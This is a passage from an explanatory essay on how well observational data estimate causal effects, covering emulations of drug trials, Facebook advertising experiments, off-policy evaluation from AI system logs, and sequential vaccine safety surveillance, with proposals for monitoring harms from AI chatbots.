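A larger review has since supported part of this finding. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. Delayed effects were again associated with worse agreement, although that result became borderline after correcting for the number of features tested. Stopping an existing medicine made no difference to agreement.

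Even a close emulation could give a different result from its trial. ONTARGET, a trial of blood pressure drugs, found a ratio of 1.01, while its emulation found 0.83. The team had checked most of its emulations against control outcomes, for which it already knew roughly what effect the drug should have. Six emulations differed from their trials by more than chance would easily explain, yet five of them had passed these checks.

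Some of the disagreement may come from the trials. EINSTEIN-PE and EINSTEIN-DVT tested the same blood thinner with almost the same design, the first in patients with clots in the lungs and the second in patients with clots in the legs. The trials gave ratios of 1.12 and 0.68, respectively, each with a wide interval, whereas the emulations gave 0.67 and 0.75.

### Predicting trials that had not finished

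For 30 of the 32 trials, the analysts could have looked up the result before they designed their study. Registering a protocol stops them from trying many analyses and keeping the best one, but they can still design the protocol with the known result in mind. Selective publication may also make the method look more accurate than it is, since a team whose emulation fails to reproduce a well-known trial's result may never write it up. Wang, Tang and colleagues could not rule out selective publication, and only 17 of their 49 studies had a public protocol.

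Wang and Schneeweiss therefore set out to predict the results of seven trials before those results were released. They presented their findings for six of the trials in April 2026 at the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). Some of these analyses are still under peer review.

| Trial | Trial's result | Prediction from claims | Claims before adjustment |
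|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) | 0.92 |
| SOUL (diabetes) | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 0.54 |
| GRADE (diabetes) | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | 1.01 (0.87–1.17) | 0.97 |
| SEPRA (diabetes) | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | 1.30 (1.16–1.44) | 1.49 |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | 1.70 |
| COBRRA-VTE (blood clots) | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 0.79 |

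SOUL is the most impressive case. In the raw data, the drug appeared to nearly halve the risk, but the adjusted estimate almost exactly matched the trial's later result. PRONOUNCE is much weaker evidence because the trial stopped early, and its interval was so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

The other two predictions were wrong by more than chance would easily explain. GRADE found a clear difference where the claims data showed none, and the presenters suggested that differences in measurement, dosing and clinical practice might explain the discrepancy. COBRRA-VTE found a larger effect than the claims data did, even though the team had classed it as a close emulation. Four of the six predictions were correct, though one of those four was nearly uninformative. This is a respectable record, but six predictions are too few to show how often predictions of this kind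 succeed.

The trials also had problems. PRONOUNCE recruited too few patients, SEPRA's investigators changed its design several times, and organizers extended both COBRRA trials by years. A prediction from existing records may therefore be the only evidence available for some time.

### Advertising at Facebook

Online advertising looks like an easier setting for observational methods. The samples are enormous, outcomes appear within days, and the platform has a lot of data on its users. Facebook also offers advertisers free randomized trials, so researchers can check observational estimates against reliable results.

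In these trials, Facebook randomly divides an advertiser's target audience in two. People in the test group may see the campaign's advertisements. When someone in the control group is about to see one, Facebook shows the next advertisement in line instead. The difference in purchases between the groups gives the campaign's effect.

The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not, as an advertiser without a trial would have to do. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 15 campaigns with 2 million to 140 million users each. The researchers tried several forms of matching and of regression, which estimates the effect of an exposure while holding the other recorded variables constant. These methods usually overestimated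 the effect of the advertisements but sometimes badly underestimated it. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three whichever method they used.

The fifteen campaigns might have been unusual, and better statistical tools might have improved the estimates. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, therefore repeated the comparison on 663 experiments, using more than 5,000 variables about each user. Many experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

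One method was a form of propensity score matching. The other was double machine learning, which trains one model to predict who will see the advertisement and another to predict who will buy. It subtracts both predictions from what happened, then checks whether people who saw the advertisement more than expected also bought more than expected. Each model makes predictions only for people whose data it was not trained on, because a model that has partly memorized its data would distort the result.

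| Median increase due to the advertisements | Randomized trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose a campaign has the median results in the bottom row, and 1,050 people saw the advertisement and bought the product. According to the trial, 1,000 of them would have bought it anyway, so the campaign produced 50 sales. Double machine learning would put that number at about 200, and matching at about 410.

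### Why thousands of variables did not remove the bias

People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online. Facebook's delivery system strengthens this link by favouring users who seem likely to do what the advertiser wants. Rival advertisers also affect exposure, since a user many companies want to reach may see a competitor's advertisement instead. The people who see an advertisement would therefore have bought more than the others even without seeing it.

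To correct for this, an analyst needs the information that determined who saw what. Facebook runs an auction for each advertising space, using predictions that it keeps updating. Most of the researchers' user data dated from the Sunday before the campaign began. They also had Facebook's estimate of how likely each person was to respond, but only from the advertisement's first auction for that person. If someone started shopping for a sofa in the second week of a furniture campaign, Facebook's predictions could change at once, but the researchers' data would not show why that person had begun to see the advertisements.

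Gordon and colleagues concluded that they had "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". To solve it, a platform would have to store the state of each auction, and Facebook probably runs billions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. They doubted that any company could make a business case for this when a randomized trial is cheaper. The 2018 study had already estimated how much information was missing. For some campaigns, the observational estimate would have matched the trial only if an unrecorded variable had more explanatory power than all the recorded variables together.

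Both methods did better when a campaign reached a smaller share of its audience, which left more unexposed people for comparison. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the advertisement.

Gordon and colleagues describe a success that also fits this explanation. In a 2021 study, Tunuguntla used his own system for bidding on advertising space, so he had a detailed record of every bid. His observational estimate matched the result of a randomized trial.

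### Learning from a system's own logs

Tunuguntla had an advantage because he knew how his system had made its decisions. When a system makes some of its choices at random and records the probability of each, an analyst can estimate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, where a "policy" is a rule for choosing what to do. The simplest version is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each outcome by the probability of the choice that came before it.

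Imagine an AI tutor that responds to homework questions with either a full solution (answer A) or a hint (answer B). For confident students it picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Of 100 confident students, 90 receive solutions and 18 of them fail the next test. The other 10 receive hints and one of them fails. To estimate how many of the 100 would have failed under each answer, divide the failures by the probability of that answer:

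all solutions: 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 failures

all hints: 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 failures

Each student who received a hint stands in for ten confident students. This is fair because chance alone decided which of them received one.

So far the weights make no difference, because the raw failure rates are also 20% and 10%. The weights matter when the probabilities differ between students. Suppose the tutor also teaches 100 struggling students and reverses the probabilities for them, because its designers think hints will help these students more.

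| | Received solutions | Failed | Received hints | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident students | 90 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Struggling students | 10 | 6 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 100 | 46 |

The totals make hints look harmful, with a 46% failure rate against 24% for solutions. The weighted estimates for all 200 students are

all solutions: (18 ÷ 0.9 + 6 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 200 = 40%

all hints: (1 ÷ 0.1 + 45 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 200 = 30%

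So hints reduce failures by 10 percentage points. In the raw comparison, hints appeared to increase failures because most hints went to students who were already likely to fail.

The calculation works because the developer knows the probabilities. If the log recorded only that the tutor gave hints half the time overall, the analyst would divide everything by 0.5 and get back the misleading 24% and 46%. The analyst could try to estimate the probabilities from other information about the students, but would be in the same position as the researchers at Facebook.

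The method also needs overlap, meaning that each group of students must sometimes get each kind of answer. Suppose the tutor always gave confident students solutions. The hints calculation would then include only struggling students and give (45 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 200 = 25%, as if no confident student could fail after a hint. An analyst can spot the problem because the weights add up to 100 students instead of 200, but no calculation can recover the missing outcomes.

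Rare answers cause a milder version of this problem. If two of the ten confident students had failed after a hint instead of one, the estimate for hints would have risen from 30% to 35%. Long interactions make the problem worse. If the tutor had a 50% chance of giving a hint in each of ten lessons, about one student in 1,024 would receive hints every time. A log that is very informative about single answers could therefore be almost useless for studying a year of them, which is the timescale that matters for slow-acting failures.

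### Which AI logs meet the condition

Logs support causal claims most clearly when the developer randomly chose between a few options and recorded the probability of each. For example, a developer might send a random 10% of conversations to a new model. Such logs contain a randomized trial, even if the developer ran it for another purpose.

Ordinary chatbot conversations come closer to meeting this condition than they might seem to. A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, so a developer who stores the model version, settings and full context could calculate the probability of any reply. But that probability is tiny. If each of 100 words had a probability of one half, the whole reply would have a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Weighting is therefore practical only for comparing two models that write nearly the same things. Randomizing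 a broader choice, such as whether the model encourages a user to take a break, is more useful.

Many logs do not meet the condition. Transcripts without recorded probabilities do not meet it, however many there are. Neither do logs from a filter that always blocks a certain request, or from a model update that reached everyone on the same day. If users pick the model from a menu, the developer does not know how likely a given person was to pick another one.

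The same problem arises when people choose whether to use the system. An analyst can use the tutor's log to find out whether hints work better than solutions for the students who use it, but not how those students would have done without a tutor. To estimate that, the analyst has to compare them with non-users and assume there is no unmeasured confounding. A developer could avoid this assumption by offering free access to a random group of students and comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not.

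People also choose when to stop using a system. If full solutions lead weaker students to stop using the tutor before the test, and the developer sees results only for those who remain, full solutions will look better than they are. The nurses' study had a similar problem with its current users of hormones. Having the system choose responses at random does not fix this unless the developer also follows the people who leave.

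### The questions for which adjustment works

The drug and advertising results are closer than they first appear. On the ratio scale that drug researchers use, a 5% increase in purchases is 1.05, and the 24% estimate from double machine learning is 1.24. That estimate is 18% too high, and the error rises to 42% for the earlier steps. In the 29 drug studies where both results are ratios, the median gap between emulation and trial was about 13%, in either direction. The advertising estimates were worse and mostly erred in the same direction, but they looked especially bad because the true effects were so small, and a 13% error would have exceeded a 5% effect in the drug studies too.

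Adjustment can therefore be good enough to detect a doubling of risk but useless for detecting a 10% rise. A rise that small may still matter if hundreds of millions of people use a product. A larger sample would not help, since the Facebook researchers already had 7.9 billion observations.

The choice of comparison also matters. Most of the successful drug studies compared patients who had started different drugs for the same illness. Their doctors had judged that all of them needed treatment, which made the groups similar. The nearest AI equivalent would compare people who had just started using one of two similar assistants. But if both assistants weakened people's skills equally, the study would find no difference between them.

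Bias is also harder to remove when a system selects people by their predicted outcome. A doctor's choice between two similar drugs may depend on habit or insurance coverage, which have little to do with the patient's risk. Facebook's system, however, chose people because they seemed likely to buy. An AI companion that sends more notifications to users who seem likely to respond would create a similar problem for studies of its effect on loneliness.

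Wang and Schneeweiss suggest using trials to measure the bias in observational data. An analyst first emulates a completed trial and records the gap between the two results. The analyst then studies a related question that no trial has answered, such as how the same drug works in different patients, and corrects the new estimate by that gap. An AI developer could similarly run a three-month trial, compare it with three months of observational data, and then use observation alone for the following years.

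This depends on the gap staying the same, which slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy event call an untestable assumption. For example, Wang and Schneeweiss emulated a trial of an injected diabetes drug and used the gap to correct their estimate for the tablet form. One way of adjusting for confounding suggested that the claims data slightly overstated the benefit, and another suggested that they slightly understated it. Correcting for the apparent overstatement moved the tablet estimate the wrong way, because the tablet trial found a larger benefit than the claims data had. The errors were small here, but they could be much larger for a slow-acting failure, because the people who still use a system after three years may differ from those who tried it for three months.

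## Vaccine surveillance that tests for harm as data arrive

The drug emulations and the Facebook studies analysed data after all of it had been collected. Health officials monitoring a new vaccine cannot wait for complete data, because millions of healthy people may receive the vaccine within months. They repeatedly compare the number of adverse events with the expected number as new records arrive, and investigate once the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

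### Whose records, and how fresh they are

The Vaccine Safety Datalink began in 1990 as a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and health care organizations across the US. The Datalink has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply electronic health records, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. The records show which vaccines each patient received, on what day, and which illnesses doctors diagnosed afterwards. The sites need to share only weekly counts by age, sex and outcome, rather than their patients' files, as Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues explain in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (2007).

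The FDA started its own system, Sentinel, in 2008 to monitor every kind of medical product it regulates. It relies heavily on insurance claims. Nelson, Wellman and colleagues (2016) report that about 20 institutions participate, in *A Synthesis of Current Surveillance Planning Methods for the Sequential Monitoring*.

Neither system receives data on events as they happen. The Datalink's files change every week, but analysts usually leave out the latest two or three months because bills from outside hospitals arrive late. Sentinel's pilot phase, Mini-Sentinel, received new data about once a quarter. *Using Freshest Feasible Data for Medical Product Safety Surveillance in Mini-Sentinel* (Yih, 2013) showed that hospital claims from three of its data partners took about six months to become 90% complete. In its plan for the 2017–18 influenza season, the Sentinel Initiative said its newest settled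 data were 9 to 12 months old on average. Most Americans who get an influenza vaccine have had it by late November, so a warning based on those data would come after the season had ended.

Starting surveillance late has the same effect as receiving data slowly. Mini-Sentinel's investigators planned five successive analyses of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, ending at about 16,000 new users. By the time they had finished the plan and run the first analysis, about 15,000 people had started the drug.

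The CDC still describes the Datalink as running weekly analyses, but its other vaccine data have become less dependable. The Scientist's *Nearly Half of Once Frequently Updated CDC Databases Are Now Outdated* reports an audit of 82 public CDC databases that the agency had updated at least monthly before 2025. By October 2025, the agency had stopped updating 38 of them without explanation, and 33 of those covered vaccination. None of the 44 databases that remained current covered vaccination. The audit shows how quickly a government can let monitoring lapse, but it looked only at the CDC's public catalogue, so it does not show that the Datalink's own analyses stopped.

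### Why weekly testing causes false alarms

By convention, investigators call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single test, so if an analyst ran 52 independent tests in a year on a harmless vaccine, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93%.

Weekly tests of the same vaccine are not independent, because each includes all the earlier data, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of tests. It is about 19% with ten evenly spaced tests and about 32% with fifty. An analyst who never stopped testing would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. Surveillance of a new vaccine also tends to cover five to ten outcomes, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

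Analysts can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at every check of the data, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. They most often use the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

### The test

Let *c* be the number of adverse events that have occurred within a set period after vaccination, and μ the number that would be expected if the vaccine had no effect. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by *R*, the expected number becomes *R* × μ. Analysts assume that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur independently. The observed count is then more probable under the higher risk than under no effect by a factor of

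*e*<sup>(1 − *R*)μ</sup> × *R*<sup>*c*</sup>

An older test by the statistician Abraham Wald requires the analyst to choose *R* in advance, and a poor choice can delay the signal or prevent it. MaxSPRT uses whichever value above 1 fits the data best, which is *c*/μ. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic for *c* above μ:

(μ − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c*/μ)

If *c* is no higher than μ, the statistic is zero. Suppose analysts expect 4 events. Then

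10 observed: (4 − 10) + 10 × ln(2.5) = 3.16

11 observed: (4 − 11) + 11 × ln(2.75) = 4.13

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) gives a signal threshold of 3.63 when surveillance ends at 20 expected events. At least eleven events would therefore be needed to raise a signal, compared with nine for a single test done only at this point. The threshold rises with the planned length of surveillance. For a programme that runs to 1,000 expected events it is 4.32, and eleven events would be too few.

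The same threshold applies from the first day, so very few cases can trigger a signal early on. The Datalink's first weekly study followed a new meningococcal vaccine from 2005. In week 12, a vaccinated adolescent developed a low platelet count when analysts expected only 0.083 cases, giving a statistic of 1.58. Lieu and colleagues calculated that a second case that week would have raised it to 4.45, above that study's threshold of 2.86. The second case came later, and by week 106 the statistic was only 0.74, with two cases against 0.73 expected.

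Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring at least three or four events before signaling harm, while still counting events from the first dose. Ruling out signals based on one or two events lets analysts lower the threshold for larger counts, which makes them more likely to detect a doubling of risk and to detect it sooner.

How long detection takes depends mostly on the size of the harm. These are Kulldorff and Silva's results for the standard test ending at 20 expected events:

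| True increase in risk | Chance of a signal | Average number of events expected by the time of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 45% | 8.7 |
| 2 times | 92% | 7.0 |
| 3 times | Nearly 100% | 2.7 |
| 4 times | Nearly 100% | 1.4 |

For a very rare illness, reaching 7 expected events can take millions of doses. The main worry about the meningococcal vaccine was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. After almost 120,000 doses, analysts expected 0.18 cases and found none. This was weak evidence of safety, because a fivefold increase in risk would still have left a 41% chance of seeing no cases. At the same rate, reaching 7 expected cases would take about 4.7 million doses.

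*Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance* (2017), a study of British general practice records, reports that a surveillance system had at least an 80% chance of detecting an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccination only if the risk rose at least fourfold. For seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which are more common, a 2.5-fold increase was enough.

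### Harms that surveillance caught

The clearest success concerns MMRV, which combines the MMR and chickenpox vaccines in one injection. The FDA licensed it in 2005. The Datalink's analysts found an excess of seizures among toddlers who received it, and in February 2008 the CDC's vaccine advisers withdrew their preference for the combined injection. Klein, Fireman and colleagues (2010) later compared 83,107 children who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received the two vaccines separately on the same day. MMRV roughly doubled the risk of a seizure with fever 7 to 10 days after vaccination (relative risk 1.98, 1.43–2.73), causing about 4.3 extra seizures for every 10,000 doses.

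Surveillance detected an excess of febrile seizures that the randomized trials had not. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children*, a review that pooled those trials, found no significant difference in vaccine-related febrile seizures and attributed this partly to the trials being too small. A trial would need about 56,000 children in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the excess that Klein and colleagues measured.

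The harm was also unusually easy to study. A febrile seizure is sudden and frightening, so parents usually take the child to a doctor. These seizures also occurred within a few days of each other. The comparison children were about the same age and had received vaccines against the same diseases, so the groups were more alike than vaccinated and unvaccinated children would have been.

The Datalink also detected a risk of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, from Rotarix, a rotavirus vaccine that the FDA licensed in 2008. Weintraub, Baggs and colleagues (2014) found six cases within a week of about 208,000 doses, where they expected 0.72. The test statistic for those numbers is 7.4, far above all the thresholds mentioned so far. But the finding was published more than five years after licensing, partly because the member sites mostly used a different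 rotavirus vaccine.

Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine is a third example. Using the Datalink, Hanson, Goddard and colleagues (2022) found 32.4 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 person-years in the three weeks after vaccination, many times the usual rate of one or two. The FDA had already added a warning in July 2021 based on spontaneous reports, so the Datalink's main contribution was to measure the risk.

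### Two tests in hindsight

RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, reached the US market in 1998 and left it in 1999 because it caused intussusception. Lieu and colleagues later ran MaxSPRT on the Datalink's records from that time to see when it would have raised an alarm. The statistic crossed the threshold in May 1999, in the sixteenth week of simulated surveillance, about when officials began to notice the problem through spontaneous reports. For a sudden and very unusual illness, active surveillance might have been no faster than spontaneous reports, although it would have shown how often the illness occurred.

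The other replay, described in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown and colleagues, 2007), applied sequential testing to drugs, using old claims from nine health plans. It covered five pairs of drugs and known side effects, and two pairs with no known link. One of the five was rofecoxib and heart attacks, the risk that led Merck to withdraw the painkiller, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004. The test gave signals for four of the five known side effects, including rofecoxib's, and for neither of the other two pairs. The signals took between 13 and 39 months to appear.

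Rofecoxib had been on sale for more than five years when Merck withdrew it, so a signal within 39 months could have prevented many heart attacks. But the investigators knew which outcome to test, and a randomized trial had found a signal sooner. In November 2000, 18 months after the drug's approval, that trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients reported more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and withdrew rofecoxib only after a second trial found the same harm in a comparison with placebo. Much of the delay came from the dispute over what the first trial meant, and a signal from insurance claims would have been easier to dispute.

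### False signals

Lieu (2012), in *Data Needs for Signal Refinement*, reviewed nine false signals from the Datalink and identified chance as an important factor. Other false signals came from faults in the data or unsuitable comparison groups. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded that the Datalink had corrected the preventable causes, but that others would affect any active surveillance system.

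A signal therefore starts an investigation. Analysts first check for errors in the data, then look at when the events happened. If the vaccine causes the events, they often cluster at a particular time after vaccination, as with MMRV, whereas unrelated illnesses should be spread evenly. Analysts may also adjust for more confounders, try another comparison group and read patients' medical charts to confirm the diagnoses.

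These checks take time, and officials may have to make a public statement before the checks are finished. In January 2023 the CDC and FDA announced that the Datalink had raised a signal for strokes in people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 vaccine. Other databases, including one covering Medicare patients, had not shown the same increase. The agencies said a real risk was very unlikely and left their vaccine advice unchanged.

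In *Accessing the Freshest Feasible Data for Conducting Active Influenza Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, Yih, Zichittella and colleagues describe how Sentinel tried to avoid its usual delays by taking claims from data partners as soon as they became available. The exercise covered 6.7 million doses of inactivated influenza vaccine in the 2013–14 season. A secondary analysis found that seizures among children aged 6 to 23 months who received influenza and pneumococcal vaccines at the same visit were 2.7 times as frequent as they had been after influenza vaccination in the past. The investigators said this finding needed further study. The exercise showed that Sentinel could work faster, but also that fresh data cost more and that the signals need careful checking.

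### Harms that surveillance missed

RotaTeq, the most widely used rotavirus vaccine in the Datalink, also causes intussusception, but much less often than RotaShield did. The FDA licensed it in February 2006. *Rapid Cycle Analysis of Pentavalent Rotavirus (RotaTeq®) Vaccine Safety* (Shui, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2008) presented interim results from weekly monitoring in the Datalink. After about 208,000 doses, there had been five cases within 30 days of vaccination, fewer than the 6.75 expected. An analysis of almost 787,000 doses, published in 2012, also found no increase.

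In 2014 a larger study of Mini-Sentinel data found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception for every 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq. At that rate, if 40% of the Datalink's first 208,000 doses were first doses, the vaccine would have caused about one extra case among them, too few for any statistical method to detect reliably. RotaTeq's main trial before licensing was designed to look for intussusception, but it gave the vaccine to only about 34,000 infants, who would have had about half an extra case between them. The early surveillance was good evidence that RotaTeq's risk was not as large as RotaShield's, which was roughly one case per 10,000 infants, but it could not rule out a small risk.

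The second miss came from averaging over too many people. Between December 2020 and June 2021, Datalink analysts monitored 23 serious outcomes after almost 12 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. None met the criteria for a signal. For inflammation of the heart or the membrane around it, the relative risk over three weeks was 1.18 (0.79–1.79) across all ages. When the analysts looked only at the first week after vaccination in people aged 12 to 39, it was about 10, with 6.3 extra cases per million doses.

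Israeli health officials and spontaneous reports had already drawn attention to heart inflammation in young men. The Datalink had the data to confirm the problem, but its main analysis combined young men with many people who were not at risk, which diluted the large increase among the young men. Analysts can test more subgroups, but then they must accept more false alarms or set higher thresholds.

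The method is also designed for illnesses that begin suddenly. Lieu and colleagues warned that if an illness develops gradually, investigators may have to read medical records to tell whether it began before or after vaccination. Their risk window was 42 days, which is far too short to detect most slow-acting failures.

### Rare doublings and small common rises

As the Facebook studies showed, a larger sample does not remove bias, and bias does the most damage when the true effect is small. In surveillance, bias can come from an error in the expected rate. A 2% error could hide a 2% increase in a common event or create the appearance of one, but it would barely change the result for a product that doubles the risk of a rare event.

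| | Rare event, doubled | Common event, up 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the product | 20 | 500,000 |
| Extra cases it causes | 20 | 10,000 |
| Typical random variation (one standard deviation) | 4.5 | 707 |
| Effect of a 2% error in the expected rate | 0.4 | 10,000 |

The extra cases exceed what random variation would explain in both columns, by over 4 standard deviations in the first and about 14 in the second. The problem is error in the expected rate, shown in the last row. A 2% error is less than half a case for the rare event but as large as the harm for the common one. If analysts set the common event's expected rate 2% too high, they miss 10,000 injuries.

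If the expected rate is 2% too low, a harmless product will appear to cause 10,000 injuries. MaxSPRT would give a statistic of about 100, compared with 7.7 for the real doubling of the rare event. The statistic measures how badly the data fit the expected rate, and with enough data even a small error in that rate produces overwhelming evidence against it.

Expected rates are often wrong by more than 2%. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of the Datalink's early development, gives an example from the first attempts at sequential testing. The team knew from earlier studies that an older whooping cough vaccine caused more seizures than its replacement, so they used this to check the method. Instead, the newer vaccine looked worse, because the number of recorded seizures had been rising over time, most likely as the sites got better at collecting data.

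The usual Poisson test treats the expected rate as known exactly. Statisticians have developed a version for rates estimated from limited data, and *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) extends it. This version can account for random error in a historical rate, but not for later changes in the rate itself.

Analysts can instead compare vaccinated people with others over the same period. This removes most of the effect of changing records but brings back the problem of finding comparable people. In the meningococcal study, matched adolescents who had come in for a check-up had 20 seizures and the vaccinated group had 12. Chance could easily explain the difference, and so could differences in health between the groups. For the COVID-19 vaccines, the Datalink's analysts compared the first three weeks after a dose with the next three, so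 everyone in the comparison had chosen vaccination. However, a harm that lasted for six weeks would have raised the rate in both periods.

Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near real-time vaccine surveillance systems, mostly in the United States, and found that only 75% of the studies had addressed confounding.

### When the records have the outcome wrong

Diagnosis codes exist largely for billing and routine care, and some are wrong. Suppose 20 recorded cases of an illness are expected, but 10 of them are really something else. If a vaccine doubles the number of true cases, the total becomes 30, and the risk appears to rise by only half. In Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, this smaller apparent increase lowers the chance of a signal from 92% to 45%.

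If records miss half the cases among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the relative risk stays the same, but detecting a harm takes twice as many doses. If they miss more cases in one group than in the other, the comparison is biased. *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children* reports that a project asking families about side effects by text message found 32.3 febrile seizures per 100,000 doses of MMRV, whereas a systematic review had found about 96. An analyst who took the expected rate from the review and the observed rate from the text messages would miss even a doubling of risk, because twice 32.3 is still well below 96.

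### Negative controls

In epidemiology, a negative control is an outcome that the product cannot plausibly affect. If an influenza vaccine appears to cause ingrown toenails, the reason may be that vaccinated people visit doctors more often. One such result is only a warning sign, but results from many negative controls can show how wrong the method tends to be.

*Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data*, from OHDSI, an international network of health data researchers, reports a test of this kind. The researchers compared disease rates after vaccination with historical rates. They used negative controls and outcomes for which they had set the true effect at 1.5, 2 or 4. One of the researchers warned that any signal from historical comparisons "has a high probability of being a false positive" until stronger studies confirm it.

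Analysts can also adjust the test for systematic error, a procedure called empirical calibration. They estimate the product's apparent effect on each negative control, measure how far those estimates spread beyond what chance would produce, and widen the margin of error for the real outcome accordingly. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines this procedure with MaxSPRT to account for both repeated testing and systematic error.

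Suppose the bias in a set of negative controls is centred on zero but varies enough that harmless products typically show relative risks between about 0.7 and 1.5. An estimate of 4 would still stand out, but even data on a billion people would not distinguish an estimate of 1.3 from bias. Calibration therefore prevents many false alarms but cannot reveal a small effect hidden by bias.

It also assumes that the real outcome has about the same bias as the controls. A control such as ingrown toenails may reveal that vaccinated people see doctors more often, but would not reveal that frail people near death tend to miss their vaccinations, which makes vaccinated people's mortality look too low.

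### What a similar system for AI would need

The vaccine systems depend on four kinds of information. AI developers and health services already hold parts of each.

| Requirement | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure records | Account logs with dates, model versions and amount of use | Use of rival products, and a link to the person's health or school records |
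| Outcomes named in advance | Hospital admissions, prescriptions, exam results | Routine records of loss of skill, emotional dependence or changed beliefs |
| A risk window | A period after first use or after a model update | Knowledge of how long most of the suspected harms take to appear |
| An expected rate | Rates in the general population or in earlier years | Rates among people who resemble users but do not use the product |

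For some harms, these gaps look manageable. An insurer could, with its members' consent, link its records to the logs of a new companion chatbot. If a million members started using it, and people like them normally have 24 hospital admissions for mania per 100,000 each year, the insurer would expect 20 admissions in the month after first use. MaxSPRT would have a 92% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, on average after about 14 admissions. As with the Datalink, the developer and the insurer could share only counts with outsiders. Somebody would still have to link the two sets of records first. Few people would want their chatbot conversations attached to their medical files, but the link would need only dates and amounts of use.

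The same system would be poor at detecting a small rise in depression, which is common, has many causes and often begins gradually. Negative controls such as appendicitis admissions would also not reveal whether lonely or unwell people were more likely to sign up, because loneliness and early symptoms of mental illness have little to do with appendicitis.

Developers could also combine weekly testing with an A/B test. If a random half of users got a new version a month before the others, analysts could compare the groups each week using the form of MaxSPRT with concurrent controls, which doesn't need a historical rate. They could detect only harms that appear within that month, because everyone would have the new version afterward.

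Nobody appears to run a public system that links chatbot use to health records in this way. The closest proposals are more general. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* for combining information on where companies have built in AI models, how people use the resulting products, and the incidents and effects that follow. They suggest data that governments could collect, drawing on how other industries share information. Their proposal would help with exposure records, but officials would also need a risk window and an expected rate to run the kind of test that detected the seizures after MMRV.

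## Reports of single events, from dabigatran to AI agents

The Datalink's analysts test for outcomes they named in advance, in people whose records they hold. Spontaneous reports have neither restriction, because anyone can submit one about any product. The FDA keeps the ones it receives in a public database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). *Pharmacovigilance study of spinal epidural hematoma reports associated with direct oral anticoagulants* describes these reports as coming from health professionals, patients and drug manufacturers. They can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for, but their number also depends on how much attention a product is getting.

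### Searching for unusual reports

Analysts search these databases for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The British drug regulator uses a measure called the proportional reporting ratio, and the Dutch monitoring centre uses a close relative, the reporting odds ratio, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. Suppose a small database contains these reports:

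| | Mention bleeding | Mention something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other drugs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of the new drug's reports that mention bleeding, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

(20 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4

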